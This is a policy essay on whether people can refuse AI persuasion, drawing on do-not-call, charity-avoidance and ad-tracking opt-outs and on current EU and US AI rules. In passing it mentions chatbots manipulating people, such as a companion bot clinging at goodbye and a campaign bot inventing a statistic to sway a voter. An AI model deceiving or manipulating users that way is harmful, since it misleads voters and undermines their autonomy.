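The consultants think disclosure matters. When asked whether it would be ethical to produce an entire ad with AI without telling the public, 20% of Republican consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones said yes. With disclosure, the figures rose to 68%, 56% and 41%. Convos, the vendor behind the Wisconsin chatbot, encourages campaigns to mention the AI in their first text, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. But vendors told NPR that their clients don't like to talk publicly about using AI, partly because the clients aren't sure how voters would react.

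People who distrust AI may not want to refuse it. They may still find an AI summary a useful place to start, as many people do with a newspaper whose politics they dislike. Behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Voters may ignore a campaign's text without objecting to AI, or read the summary at the top of their search results while wishing it weren't there. The only way to find out who wants to refuse AI is to make refusing easy and see who does.

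## Opt-outs from calls, mail and visits

Americans have been able to refuse sales calls in advance since 2003. The National Do Not Call Registry, a list of phone numbers that most telemarketers may not call, held 258.5 million numbers on September 30, 2025, according to the *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Registrations ranged from 57 per 100 residents in Alaska to 96 in New Hampshire. Some people register several numbers, so the share of people who have refused is lower, but it is clearly large. Registering is also stronger evidence of what people want than ignoring a text, because it takes some effort.

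### How the registry works

Anyone can add a home or mobile number to the National Do Not Call Registry for free, online or by phone. Sales calls can take up to 31 days to stop, because telemarketers only have to check their calling lists against the registry every 31 days. The FTC gives them the registered numbers but no other information about the owners, and they may use the numbers only to avoid calling them. A company that calls anyway risks a fine of up to $53,088 per call. Registrations were originally set to expire after five years, but Congress removed the time limit in 2008, before any had expired.

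The registry doesn't cover calls from political organisations, charities or people conducting surveys, although a survey that includes a sales pitch counts as a sales call. A company may also call a registered number if the owner has given it written permission, bought something from it in the past 18 months, or made an inquiry in the past three months. The owner can end this exception by asking the company to stop. The FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* acknowledges that many people think such calls break the rules, often because they don't realise that a single purchase counts as a business relationship. A similar exception in a law on AI persuasion would exempt every assistant a person already uses.

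If the voter registers her number, a firm selling solar panels has to stop calling her, but the campaign doesn't. Political calls fall outside the FTC's telemarketing rule, so under that rule the campaign could ignore even a direct request to stop. She may get more help from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks. The FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules* explains that automated calls and texts to mobile phones generally need the recipient's prior consent, even from a campaign. But this depends on how the campaign sends its messages, and a person probably sent her the first one, so it may not have needed her consent. The FCC has also ruled on AI-generated voices, but that ruling covers calls and doesn't help with a text.

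Campaigns could choose to respect the registry. TCPAWorld's *FTC Announces 2027 Telemarketer Fees* (2026) reports that political callers can download the whole registry for free, while most large telemarketers have to pay. In the year to September 2025, only 709 exempt organisations used it, including charities, pollsters and businesses that call only their own customers.

### Why a court upheld it

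Telemarketers argued that the registry violated the First Amendment, partly because it restricted their calls but not political or charitable ones. In *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit rejected this argument and upheld the registry in full.

American courts let the government restrict advertising more easily than other speech. The government must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and fit it reasonably well. The court accepted two interests, privacy at home and protection from fraud and abusive selling. To judge whether the registry advanced them, it used the telemarketers' own estimate that the average consumer had received 2.64 sales calls a week. For the 50 million numbers registered by then, that came to about 6.85 billion calls a year. The court found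 that the registry would stop enough of these calls to advance both interests, though it would not stop all of them.

The court also thought the fit was reasonable because the registry blocked only calls to people who had refused them, as the law in *Rowan* did with mail. It called this an "opt-in" system because people sign up for the protection, although in doing so they opt out of calls.

The telemarketers suggested that people could ask each company to stop calling. The government had relied on that approach since the 1990s, and the court listed its problems. People had to repeat the request to every company, so each company had "one free chance" to call them. Many companies ignored the requests. People couldn't check whether a company had removed their number, and to prove a violation they needed records of the calls and of their own requests. The court also rejected the suggestion that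 people should buy call-blocking devices, because they would have to pay to compete in a "technological arms race" with the industry.

A voter who replies "stop" to each campaign is relying on much the same company-by-company system, in which every new candidate can contact her once before she opts out. A sales call annoys her for a moment, but if she answers a persuasive chatbot just before an election, it could change her vote.

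It is less clear that the ruling would support a register covering political chatbots, because the court's first reason for upholding the registry was that it restricted only sales calls. But the court also relied on *Martin*, where the speech was religious.

The case for exempting campaigns also depended on facts that may have changed. In 1991 Congress found that unwanted sales calls were a far bigger problem than political calls, which were rarer and more expected. The Cleveland voter now gets up to five political texts a day, which is more than the number of sales calls the average consumer received in a week. The FTC also reasoned that political callers have more to lose by deceiving or annoying people, because they want to win them over to a cause. That is still true of a campaign's own supporters, but a campaign loses little by annoying people who weren't going to vote for its candidate.

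### Callers who ignore the list

Companies are supposed to avoid calling the numbers on the registry, but the registry doesn't block calls, so it does little about callers who are already breaking the law. The FTC received 5.0 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2021 fiscal year, 2.1 million in 2024 and 2.6 million in 2025. About 1.6 million of the 2025 complaints concerned robocalls, which play a recorded message, and about 800,000 concerned live callers. The FTC checks that a number is on the registry before accepting a complaint about a live caller, so the complaints about live callers came from people who had already opted out of such calls.

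Monthly robocall complaints rose from about 63,000 in late 2009 to more than 375,000 in the 2017 fiscal year, then fell to about 92,000 in 2024 before rising to 133,000 in 2025. The FTC attributes the long fall partly to its enforcement. But nobody verifies the complaints, and people may stop complaining if nothing seems to happen. Complaint counts also don't measure how many calls law-abiding companies decided not to make, and preventing those calls was presumably most of the registry's benefit.

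Illegal calling grew because it became cheap and hard to trace. Internet telephony lets someone place huge numbers of calls from anywhere in the world, and callers can easily fake the number the recipient sees. The FTC has filed 173 lawsuits since 2003 and collected nearly $400 million, but the penalty per call can be small. Citizens Disability, for example, will pay $1 million to settle FTC allegations that it made tens of millions of illegal calls. That is a few cents per call, compared with a legal maximum of more than $53,000.

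Regulators have therefore turned to the phone companies that carry the calls. In 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,300 providers from a database of companies taking steps against robocalls, which in effect disconnected them from the US network. In September 2026, state attorneys general asked the FCC to make phone companies vet their customers better (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies*). On November 19, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). But intermediaries can have legal defences. In March 2024, a federal judge dismissed an FTC case against an internet phone provider under Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for what other people send through them.

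The same approach could help enforce refusals of AI persuasion. A regulator would struggle to find every campaign that ignored refusals, but a few vendors and phone companies carry messages for many campaigns. The approach would help less against a caller who ran a freely available model and found a careless carrier.

### Whether refusals send calls to other people

One person's refusal may also affect people who haven't refused. *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, by the economists Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png, tested this using the timing of the registry's launch. Registration opened on June 27, 2003, and telemarketers had until October 1 to stop calling the first wave, the people who registered by August 31. If telemarketers then moved their calls to unregistered people, more of those people should have registered after October 1 in markets with a large first wave.

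A first wave of do-not-call registrations that was 1% larger was associated with 3.1% more registrations later. The effect was stronger in markets that were larger, more racially diverse or more varied in education level. According to HKUST (2017), the researchers think that the people least interested in telemarketing offers registered first, which made calling the remaining people more profitable, so telemarketers called them more and some of them then registered too.

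The study measured registrations, not calls, so the extra calls are an inference. People might instead have registered because their neighbours did, or because they heard that the registry worked. The researchers considered social influence but thought redirected calls were the better explanation, since the increase in registrations followed enforcement.

Hui (2014), in *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?*, concludes that a register can help marketers, because they can avoid wasting time on people who have opted out. He advises marketers not to pester people who haven't registered, or those people will register too.

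The spillover could be smaller with chatbots. A telemarketer who skips one household has time to phone another, but a chatbot can already talk to everyone who answers, so a refusal frees up little. Campaigns still pay to send texts, though, and they could spend the savings on sending more to voters who haven't refused. If the voters who refuse are the hardest to persuade, as the first wave seems to have been, those who remain would be worth more effort. People who find it difficult to refuse could then end up worse off than before, while those who find it easy are spared.

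### Avoiding fundraisers

People who register may simply dislike interruptions. Two field experiments with human fundraisers give more evidence about why people avoid a request and whether it would have worked on them.

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers door to door to collect for a local children's hospital with an excellent reputation and for an out-of-state charity (NBER, *Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*). Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob giving the exact time of the visit, and some of these flyers had a "Do Not Disturb" box the household could tick.

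The flyers reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9–25%. If people mainly enjoyed giving, the warning would have encouraged them to be at home. When the flyer had an opt-out box to tick, giving fell by about 30%, and List and DellaVigna (2012) report that most of the loss was in gifts of less than $10. Those small gifts seem to have come largely from people who would rather not have given but disliked saying no.

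In the 2009 working paper, DellaVigna and colleagues also estimated the cost to people of saying no, at $3.50 for the local charity and $1.40 for the other one. Someone who would pay $3.50 to avoid refusing may well give a couple of dollars and still wish that nobody had knocked. On average, the visits left potential donors worse off. That calculation leaves out the benefit to the hospital's patients, so it doesn't show that the campaign did more harm than good.

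In *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman studied shoppers at a supermarket before Christmas. Salvation Army bell ringers stood at one or both main entrances, which made them easier or harder to avoid. They either just rang the bell or also said "please give". The spoken request increased giving by more than half, but when another door had no bell ringer, about a third of shoppers went out of their way to avoid being asked. Far fewer avoided bell ringers who didn't speak.

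Giving also rose when bell ringers covered both doors, so some of the people who used the door without a bell ringer would have given if they had been unable to avoid the request. Andreoni and colleagues think shoppers avoid a direct request because they know it will arouse their empathy and make them give, and not just because saying no is embarrassing.

### What this suggests about refusing AI

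In these experiments, between about a tenth and a third of people avoided a request when they only had to leave a door unanswered or walk a few extra steps. The proportion depended heavily on how the fundraiser behaved, with many more people avoiding the same charity at the same door when the fundraiser spoke. A chatbot that waits for questions would probably prompt fewer refusals than one that keeps sending messages, even if both argued equally well.

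The two kinds of opt-out also seem to attract different people. The first to register against sales calls were apparently poor prospects, so telemarketers lost few sales. Fundraisers lost people who would have given. If those who refuse a campaign's chatbot are like the early registrants, the campaign benefits from knowing whom to skip. If they are like the people the fundraisers lost, the campaign loses voters it could have won over and has a strong reason to resist the refusal or get around it. Voters who refuse because they know they are easily persuaded would be in the second group.

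Social pressure should matter less when nobody is at the door. DellaVigna and colleagues expect their results to apply to other high-pressure methods, such as phone appeals, but less to letters, and a text is closer to a letter. People still feel some obligation to software, as did the participant who reassured a clinging companion chatbot. An AI can also persuade people without much of this pressure, as one did when it raised more money than professional canvassers for Save the Children in written chats.

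Someone who gives $5 to end an awkward visit knows that she gave in and can avoid the next visit, but if she accepts a bad argument, she usually thinks she has learned something and may see no reason to refuse next time. The number of people who refuse an AI persuader could therefore understate how many it has misled.

DellaVigna and colleagues would rather let households opt out of a visit than create a do-not-solicit list for charities. With a flyer, people know who is coming and why, so they can turn away one charity and welcome another. Similarly, a campaign's first text could announce that a chatbot will argue for the candidate if the voter replies, and offer her a way to decline. But she would have to decline each campaign separately, the same burden that made company-by-company refusals fail.

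## Opt-outs from profiling and targeted advertising

Online advertisers can use profiling to decide whom to reach and what to show them. Several laws and industry schemes let people refuse this, and the share who do so varies widely. Opt-outs under one American scheme covered 0.23% of ads, but when iPhone apps had to ask before tracking people, about half or more refused by most estimates. The schemes differ mainly in how they ask people, so they are useful evidence for anyone designing a right to decline persuasion by AI.

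### An objection that companies can't overrule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Article 21, set out in *Rights of the data subject*, lets people object to some uses of their data, but a company can often continue if it shows compelling grounds. If someone objects to the use of their data for direct marketing, or for profiling related to it, the company must stop whatever its grounds. People can make this objection at any time without giving a reason, and according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data*, the company has to stop as soon as it receives it. The company must also tell people about this right, separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them.

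Tanya O'Carroll, who works on technology policy and human rights in London, tried to use this right against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2017, soon after she learned she was pregnant, Facebook began showing her ads about babies, though she hadn't yet told people in her private life. She sued in 2022. Meta replied that advertisers could target only groups of at least 100 people and that its ads therefore weren't direct marketing, according to the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight*.

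Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), intervened in the case and disagreed with Meta. The ICO's *O'Carroll v Meta* argues that online ads targeted at particular people are direct marketing, and that O'Carroll therefore had an absolute right to object. Meta settled in March 2025, agreeing to stop using her data to target ads at her, and she kept her account. Even if Meta's argument about groups is sound, it would not help a campaign whose chatbot writes to one voter at a time.

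Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the question. O'Carroll's lawyer told the Law Gazette that other people could complain to the ICO for free if Meta ignored their objections, and that the ICO would probably side with them. Six months later, however, Meta announced that British adults could either accept personalised ads or pay to see no ads. Meta's *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in the UK* (2025) lists the price as £2.99 a month on the web and £3.99 on phones. The ICO (2025) welcomed this, noting that Meta had lowered the starting price to nearly half what EU users paid.

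Neither option gives other people what O'Carroll got, a free account without targeted ads. Meta said of her case that no business has to give away its services. But she hadn't asked for an account without ads, and Meta could still earn money by showing her ads chosen without using her data.

EU users do have something like that option, because the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Meta to offer an equivalent service that uses less personal data. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, examined the screens Meta introduced in January 2026. Users first choose between paying for no ads and continuing with ads. Only those who continue with ads can then choose between personalised and less personalised ads, and BEUC thinks Meta has probably preselected personalised ads for most of them. If they choose less personalised ads, Meta warns that ad breaks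 may interrupt their browsing.

BEUC campaigns for consumers and didn't measure how many people chose each option, but the design seems likely to discourage refusal. An earlier version was worse because it told users they were "all set" after the first choice, so many probably never saw the second.

### A feed without profiling

Platforms also use profiling to decide which posts people see and in what order. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't depend on profiling (Article 38), and to make the choice between feeds easy to reach (Article 27). Meta offered such a feed, but Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, complained that Meta had hidden it behind a logo and that people who switched to it lost direct access to their messages. Meta's apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever someone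 reopened them or moved to another section.

Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled in its favour on October 2. As Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that someone who picks the unprofiled feed has made a deliberate choice, and that opening another part of the app doesn't undo it. In the court's view, making users choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice last and make it easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

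The deadline would have given Dutch users the new setting before their parliamentary election on October 29, which had made the matter urgent. Meta said the work would take at least six to twelve months. The day before the election, an appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling and more than two months after the election. Roughly 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

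In March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta would have reached the old maximum after 50 days, and the court considered that too weak an incentive for a company of its wealth. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. It also complained that the unprofiled feed lacked essential functions, but it made no legal claim about this, so the courts didn't order Meta to restore them. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri writes that if Meta wins, Dutch users may go back to the version used in the rest of the EU.

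Even checking whether Meta had obeyed the order was difficult. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of testing with help from users and technical experts. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often shows different groups different versions of a screen, so the testers couldn't tell whether an odd result was an experiment, a bug or a breach. By August they had concluded that Meta seemed to be complying. A regulator checking whether a chatbot had stopped trying to persuade someone would have a harder job, because the chatbot writes something different in every conversation.

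It isn't clear how many people want the unprofiled feed. Fabbri leaves the question open and notes that in August 2025 the European Commission was still seeking outside experts to help it find out how often people switch.

### Political ads that need permission

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 goes further for political advertising by requiring an opt-in. Anyone who uses personal data to target online political ads must have collected the data from the person concerned, and must have her explicit consent to use it specifically for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not profile her using sensitive data, such as her religion, health or political opinions.

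The regulation also addresses two common ways of pressuring people to consent. If someone has refused by automated means, such as a browser setting, companies may not ask them again unless circumstances have changed substantially. Companies must also give anyone who doesn't consent an equivalent version of the service without political advertising. Parties and other non-profit groups can still write to their own members, former members and subscribers, provided they use only subscription data and don't select who gets which message.

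These rules have applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. They would have been a good test of how many people agree to political targeting when they have to opt in, but the two largest sellers of online ads, Google and Meta, stopped selling political ads in the EU. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024), Google objected mainly to the broad definition of political advertising and the lack of reliable data on local elections. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta put more weight on the limits on targeting, which it thought would make ads less relevant. So the opt-in was probably one reason they stopped, but not the only one.

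Their withdrawal was incomplete. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found politicians' ads still running in September, and Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes platforms' systemic failure to enforce their rules during Hungary's April election.

It may also have helped some parties more than others. Who Targets Me, which tracks political ads, reports in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of the spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. Who Targets Me thinks that losing the ads hurt the centre most and probably helped shape the result in the state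 of Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. Spending figures alone can't establish that, since nobody knows how many votes the ads would have won. Dachwitz, in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (2026), thinks that eastern German campaigns became more varied without the ads, but that feed algorithms, which reward populism, became more important.

People who would have agreed to see targeted political ads can no longer get them from Meta or Google. If a right to refuse is too expensive for companies to administer, it can block persuasion that some people want, as the Struthers ban on doorbell ringing did. If developers had to obtain and record consent before their chatbots discussed politics, some might stop them from discussing it with anyone.

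### Opting out in the United States

American advertisers set up an opt-out scheme called AdChoices in 2010. A small icon on each ad links to a website where people can ask companies to stop using their browsing history to choose ads. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, measured the scheme's use with transaction data from an ad exchange, a market where advertisers bid for space on web pages. Only 0.23% of the ads shown to Americans went to people who had opted out, although people express strong concerns about privacy in surveys.

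One reason may be that the scheme is hard to use. For most of its history it stored each refusal in a cookie, a small file in the browser, so people who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted their refusal. In AdExchanger's *Heading Back Into The Trenches Of Notice And Choice*, a reporter who covers advertising describes failing to stop an ad for a video game. The body that runs AdChoices replied that the control the reporter had used wasn't part of AdChoices. Written explanations don't help much. *An Empirical Analysis of Data Deletion* found that over 80% of the privacy policies it examined left out important details about a choice, such as whether opting out of targeted ads would also stop the tracking.

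Johnson and colleagues also estimated that ads shown to people who had opted out sold for 52% less than comparable ads. Publishers and the exchange lost about $8.58 in ad spending per opted-out American. Because so few people opted out, this reduced total revenue by only about 0.1%. If half of all users opted out and the discount stayed the same, revenue would fall by about a quarter. The industry could therefore afford a scheme that hardly anyone used, and had good reason not to make opting out easier. The figures also weaken Meta's complaint about giving its services away, since ads shown to people who refused profiling still earned almost half as much as comparable ads.

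Do Not Track was meant to replace all this clicking with one browser setting. When someone turned it on, the browser sent a message with every page request asking the site not to track them. The FTC supported the idea in 2010, and the main browsers soon added the setting. By 2018 about 23% of American adults had turned it on, according to a survey by DuckDuckGo, a search company that promotes itself on privacy.

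The Do Not Track signal failed because no law required websites to act on it. A working group of browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates spent years trying to agree on what "tracking" meant and what sites had to stop doing. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers could then argue for ignoring it because it no longer showed that a person had chosen anything. A 2013 California law only required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, and a site could comply by stating that it did nothing. The working group closed in 2019, and Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because sites could use the signal to help identify people.

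Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, works in much the same way, but the law gives it a definite meaning. California residents have a right to tell businesses not to sell their personal data, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid request. The statute already defined a sale, so nobody had to agree on what tracking was. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations by California's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. The right now also covers sharing data for ads based on people's activity across sites. From January 1, 2027, another California law will require browsers to include a setting that sends such a signal.

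The signal has limits that matter for political persuasion. It doesn't stop a company from using what it has learned about people on its own site. California's privacy law also covers businesses but not candidates' campaigns. A voter's signal can therefore reduce the data that companies sell about her, but the law doesn't require a campaign to honor it.

### Moving the question and the button

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, whereas previously people had to opt out. The prompt's choices are "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and people can also use a single setting to refuse every app in advance. Without permission, an app can't read the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Some apps may still try to recognise phones in other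 ways, which Apple forbids but can't block as easily.

Estimates of how many people agree vary widely. In the first weeks, the analytics firm Flurry put the figure at about 4% in the United States and 12% worldwide. A year later AppsFlyer, which measures the results of app advertising, put it at 46% worldwide. The firms studied different apps and counted in different ways, and some people may agree for an app they trust after refusing others. Even by AppsFlyer's figure, about half refused.

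Apple's prompt differed from AdChoices in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. An experiment on consent pop-ups gives clearer evidence about one of them. EU privacy rules generally require websites to get consent before tracking visitors, so they should treat silence as refusal. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues had 40 people install a browser extension that showed them different pop-ups as they browsed. Consent rose by 22–23 percentage points when the pop-up's first page had no button for refusing, and fell by 8–20 points when that page showed more detailed options. Whether the pop-up was a banner or blocked the whole page made no difference.

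Forty people is a small sample, though each answered many pop-ups. The result is also plausible, because people who want to read a page usually press whichever button gets them there soonest. Websites evidently knew this, because when Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 British sites that used the most popular consent tools, only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: explicit consent, no preticked boxes, and refusing as easy as accepting. Hiding the refusal button is a dark pattern, and two years after the law took effect, most of the industry had adopted some dark pattern.

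### What makes people more likely to refuse

| Scheme | If the person does nothing | Steps needed to refuse | How long a refusal lasts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR objection to direct marketing | Marketing continues | One request per company | Until the person changes her mind | Regulators and courts |
| DSA feed without profiling (Meta, Netherlands) | Profiled feed | A menu on the main screen | Across sections and visits, since January 2026 | European Commission, national regulators and courts |
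| Targeted political ads under Regulation 2024/900 | No targeting | None | Companies may not normally ask again after an automated refusal | Data protection regulators |
| AdChoices | Ads based on browsing | Click an icon, visit a website, choose companies | Often until she deletes her cookies | The ad industry |
| Do Not Track | No signal | One browser setting | Until she changes it | Nobody |
| Global Privacy Control | No signal in most browsers | One browser setting or add-on | Until she changes it | State officials, such as California's attorney general |
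| Apple's prompt | No tracking | One tap per app, or one setting for all | Until she changes it | Apple |
| EU consent pop-ups | No tracking, in law | One click, or several if the site hides the button | Varies by site | Data protection regulators |

People seem most likely to refuse when they are asked directly and can answer in one step. Far fewer refuse when they have to find out that they can and then go somewhere else to do it. The 23% figure for Do Not Track comes from a survey, while the 0.23% figure for AdChoices is a share of ads, so the two measure different things. Still, people's opinions about tracking seem unlikely to explain much of a hundredfold gap.

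The legal default matters less if companies control the screen. Consent pop-ups treat silence as refusal, yet moving one button changed people's answers in more than a fifth of visits. Apple's default held up better because Apple wrote the prompt and apps couldn't redesign it. But Apple isn't neutral either, since it also sells ads, and in 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million over how it had implemented the prompt.

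Persistence and enforcement probably do little to encourage people to refuse, since few would know about them, but they determine whether a refusal achieves anything. Do Not Track was easy to turn on and lasted indefinitely, but it had almost no effect on the sites people visited. The choice of an unprofiled feed on Meta's platforms was backed by law from the start, but it didn't last beyond a visit until a court imposed daily penalties.

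High refusal rates don't prove that people have thought carefully about what they are refusing. Apple chose the word "track" in its prompt, and it sounds sinister. If an assistant asked at first use whether it might try to change a person's mind about politics, most people might say no, but many of them would probably agree to let it "share other points of view". Whoever wrote the question would strongly influence how many people refused.

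### Refusing the data but not the argument

Only the political opt-in restricts persuasion itself. The other rights limit what a persuader may know about someone, but not how much it may argue with her. AI seems to persuade mainly by presenting a lot of information, and only slightly by tailoring it to the person. A voter who used every setting in the table could therefore face a chatbot almost as persuasive as before. The chatbot could also ask her about herself, and she would probably tell it much of what it needed to know.

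Data rights can still affect whether a persuader reaches a voter. The Wisconsin group texted voters it had identified as undecided, which is profiling whether or not its chatbot then tailored its arguments. A phone number is also personal data, and the ICO treats messages that promote a political party as direct marketing. A British voter can therefore stop a party from using her number to text her by objecting, even if its chatbot would have sent everyone the same arguments. She has to object to each party separately, but she doesn't have to show that anyone profiled or manipulated her.

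Opting out of profiling works only when the persuader needs a person's data to reach her. It doesn't help with an assistant that she opens herself, or with an AI summary that a search engine shows to everyone. Turning off personalisation there may change which arguments or ads she sees, but she would need a different kind of refusal to stop the assistant from arguing.

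## Rules and settings that apply to AI systems now

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States gives people a general right to tell an AI to stop trying to persuade them. Their laws ban some methods of influence, require some systems to disclose that they are AI, require consent for some calls, and entitle some customers to deal with a human. Developers also make their own promises and offer their own settings, which they can change at any time.

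### Bans on manipulative methods

The EU's ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2, 2025, under Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

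Article 5 covers a system's effects as well as its objective, so regulators don't always have to prove that anyone intended the distortion and can mostly avoid the question of what a chatbot intends. The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle in politics. Suppose a campaign's chatbot invents a statistic and a voter switches candidates because of it. The deception changed her decision, but it isn't obvious that one changed vote significantly harms anybody.

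The ban on manipulation does not cover a chatbot that persuades people honestly. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves.

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule for online platforms only, but Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface. It could apply to a companion app whose chatbot responds to a user's goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say. A blacklist would name designs that are unfair in all circumstances,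 and the Commission could add to it on its own. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect much of the EU.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act covers commerce, so it wouldn't apply to a candidate asking for a vote. Nor would its rules on deceptive design cover a good argument for buying a vacuum cleaner. The Commission's own impact assessment favoured banning any personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 would ban ads based on profiling only if the trader uses sensitive data or knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect people well against AI agents. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents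 the member states, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so they could hardly help anyone before 2028.

### Duties to disclose an AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But the Omnibus did not change the substance of the transparency duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses.

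Article 50 also requires providers to mark the content their systems generate. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that systems already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026 to start. People who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it.

In the United States, these duties come mostly from the states. Since July 2019, California has made it unlawful to use a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. The law defines "online" as appearing on a public website or app, so a campaign could argue that its text messages aren't covered.

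Newer laws concentrate on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. California's, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders to take a break if the operator knows the user is a minor. Both laws also require operators to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. A Washington State law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 goes beyond disclosure by restricting manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged. None of these laws was written for a campaign's chatbot, which doesn't offer companionship and is usually meant to have only one conversation with each user.

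The FCC proposed transparency requirements for AI-generated calls and texts in August 2024, in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*. Such a rule would help the voter who gets a first text from a person and then replies from software, but it would not necessarily require the campaign to disclose what it had instructed the software to argue. The laws already in force don't require that either, although in experiments people resisted a chatbot much better after seeing its instructions than after seeing a label.

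### Consent before an AI calls

American law comes closest to a right to decline AI persuasion in its rules on phone calls that use AI voices. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) requires callers to get people's consent before using an "artificial or prerecorded voice", except in an emergency or where the FCC has granted an exemption. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (February 2024) confirmed that this covers AI-generated voices. The FCC reasoned that such a voice is artificial because no person is speaking, and it refused to exempt AI that talks as a live agent would.

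This rule applies whether or not the caller is honest. The FCC accepted that some AI calls would neither deceive nor annoy anyone, but said that people could "themselves choose whether to receive them". The rule is opt-in, so it protects voters who have done nothing. Unlike the Do Not Call registry, it also applies to political callers.

The ruling carries less weight in court than it did in 2024. In *McLaughlin* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal district courts don't have to follow an agency's interpretation of a statute. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that AI calls need consent anyway, because the word "artificial" is in the statute itself and nobody can plausibly deny that an AI voice is artificial. That seems right, but courts may read other parts of the law more loosely than the FCC does. FCC rules had long required written consent for prerecorded sales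 calls. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court decided in early 2026, in a case against a pest control company, that spoken consent was enough.

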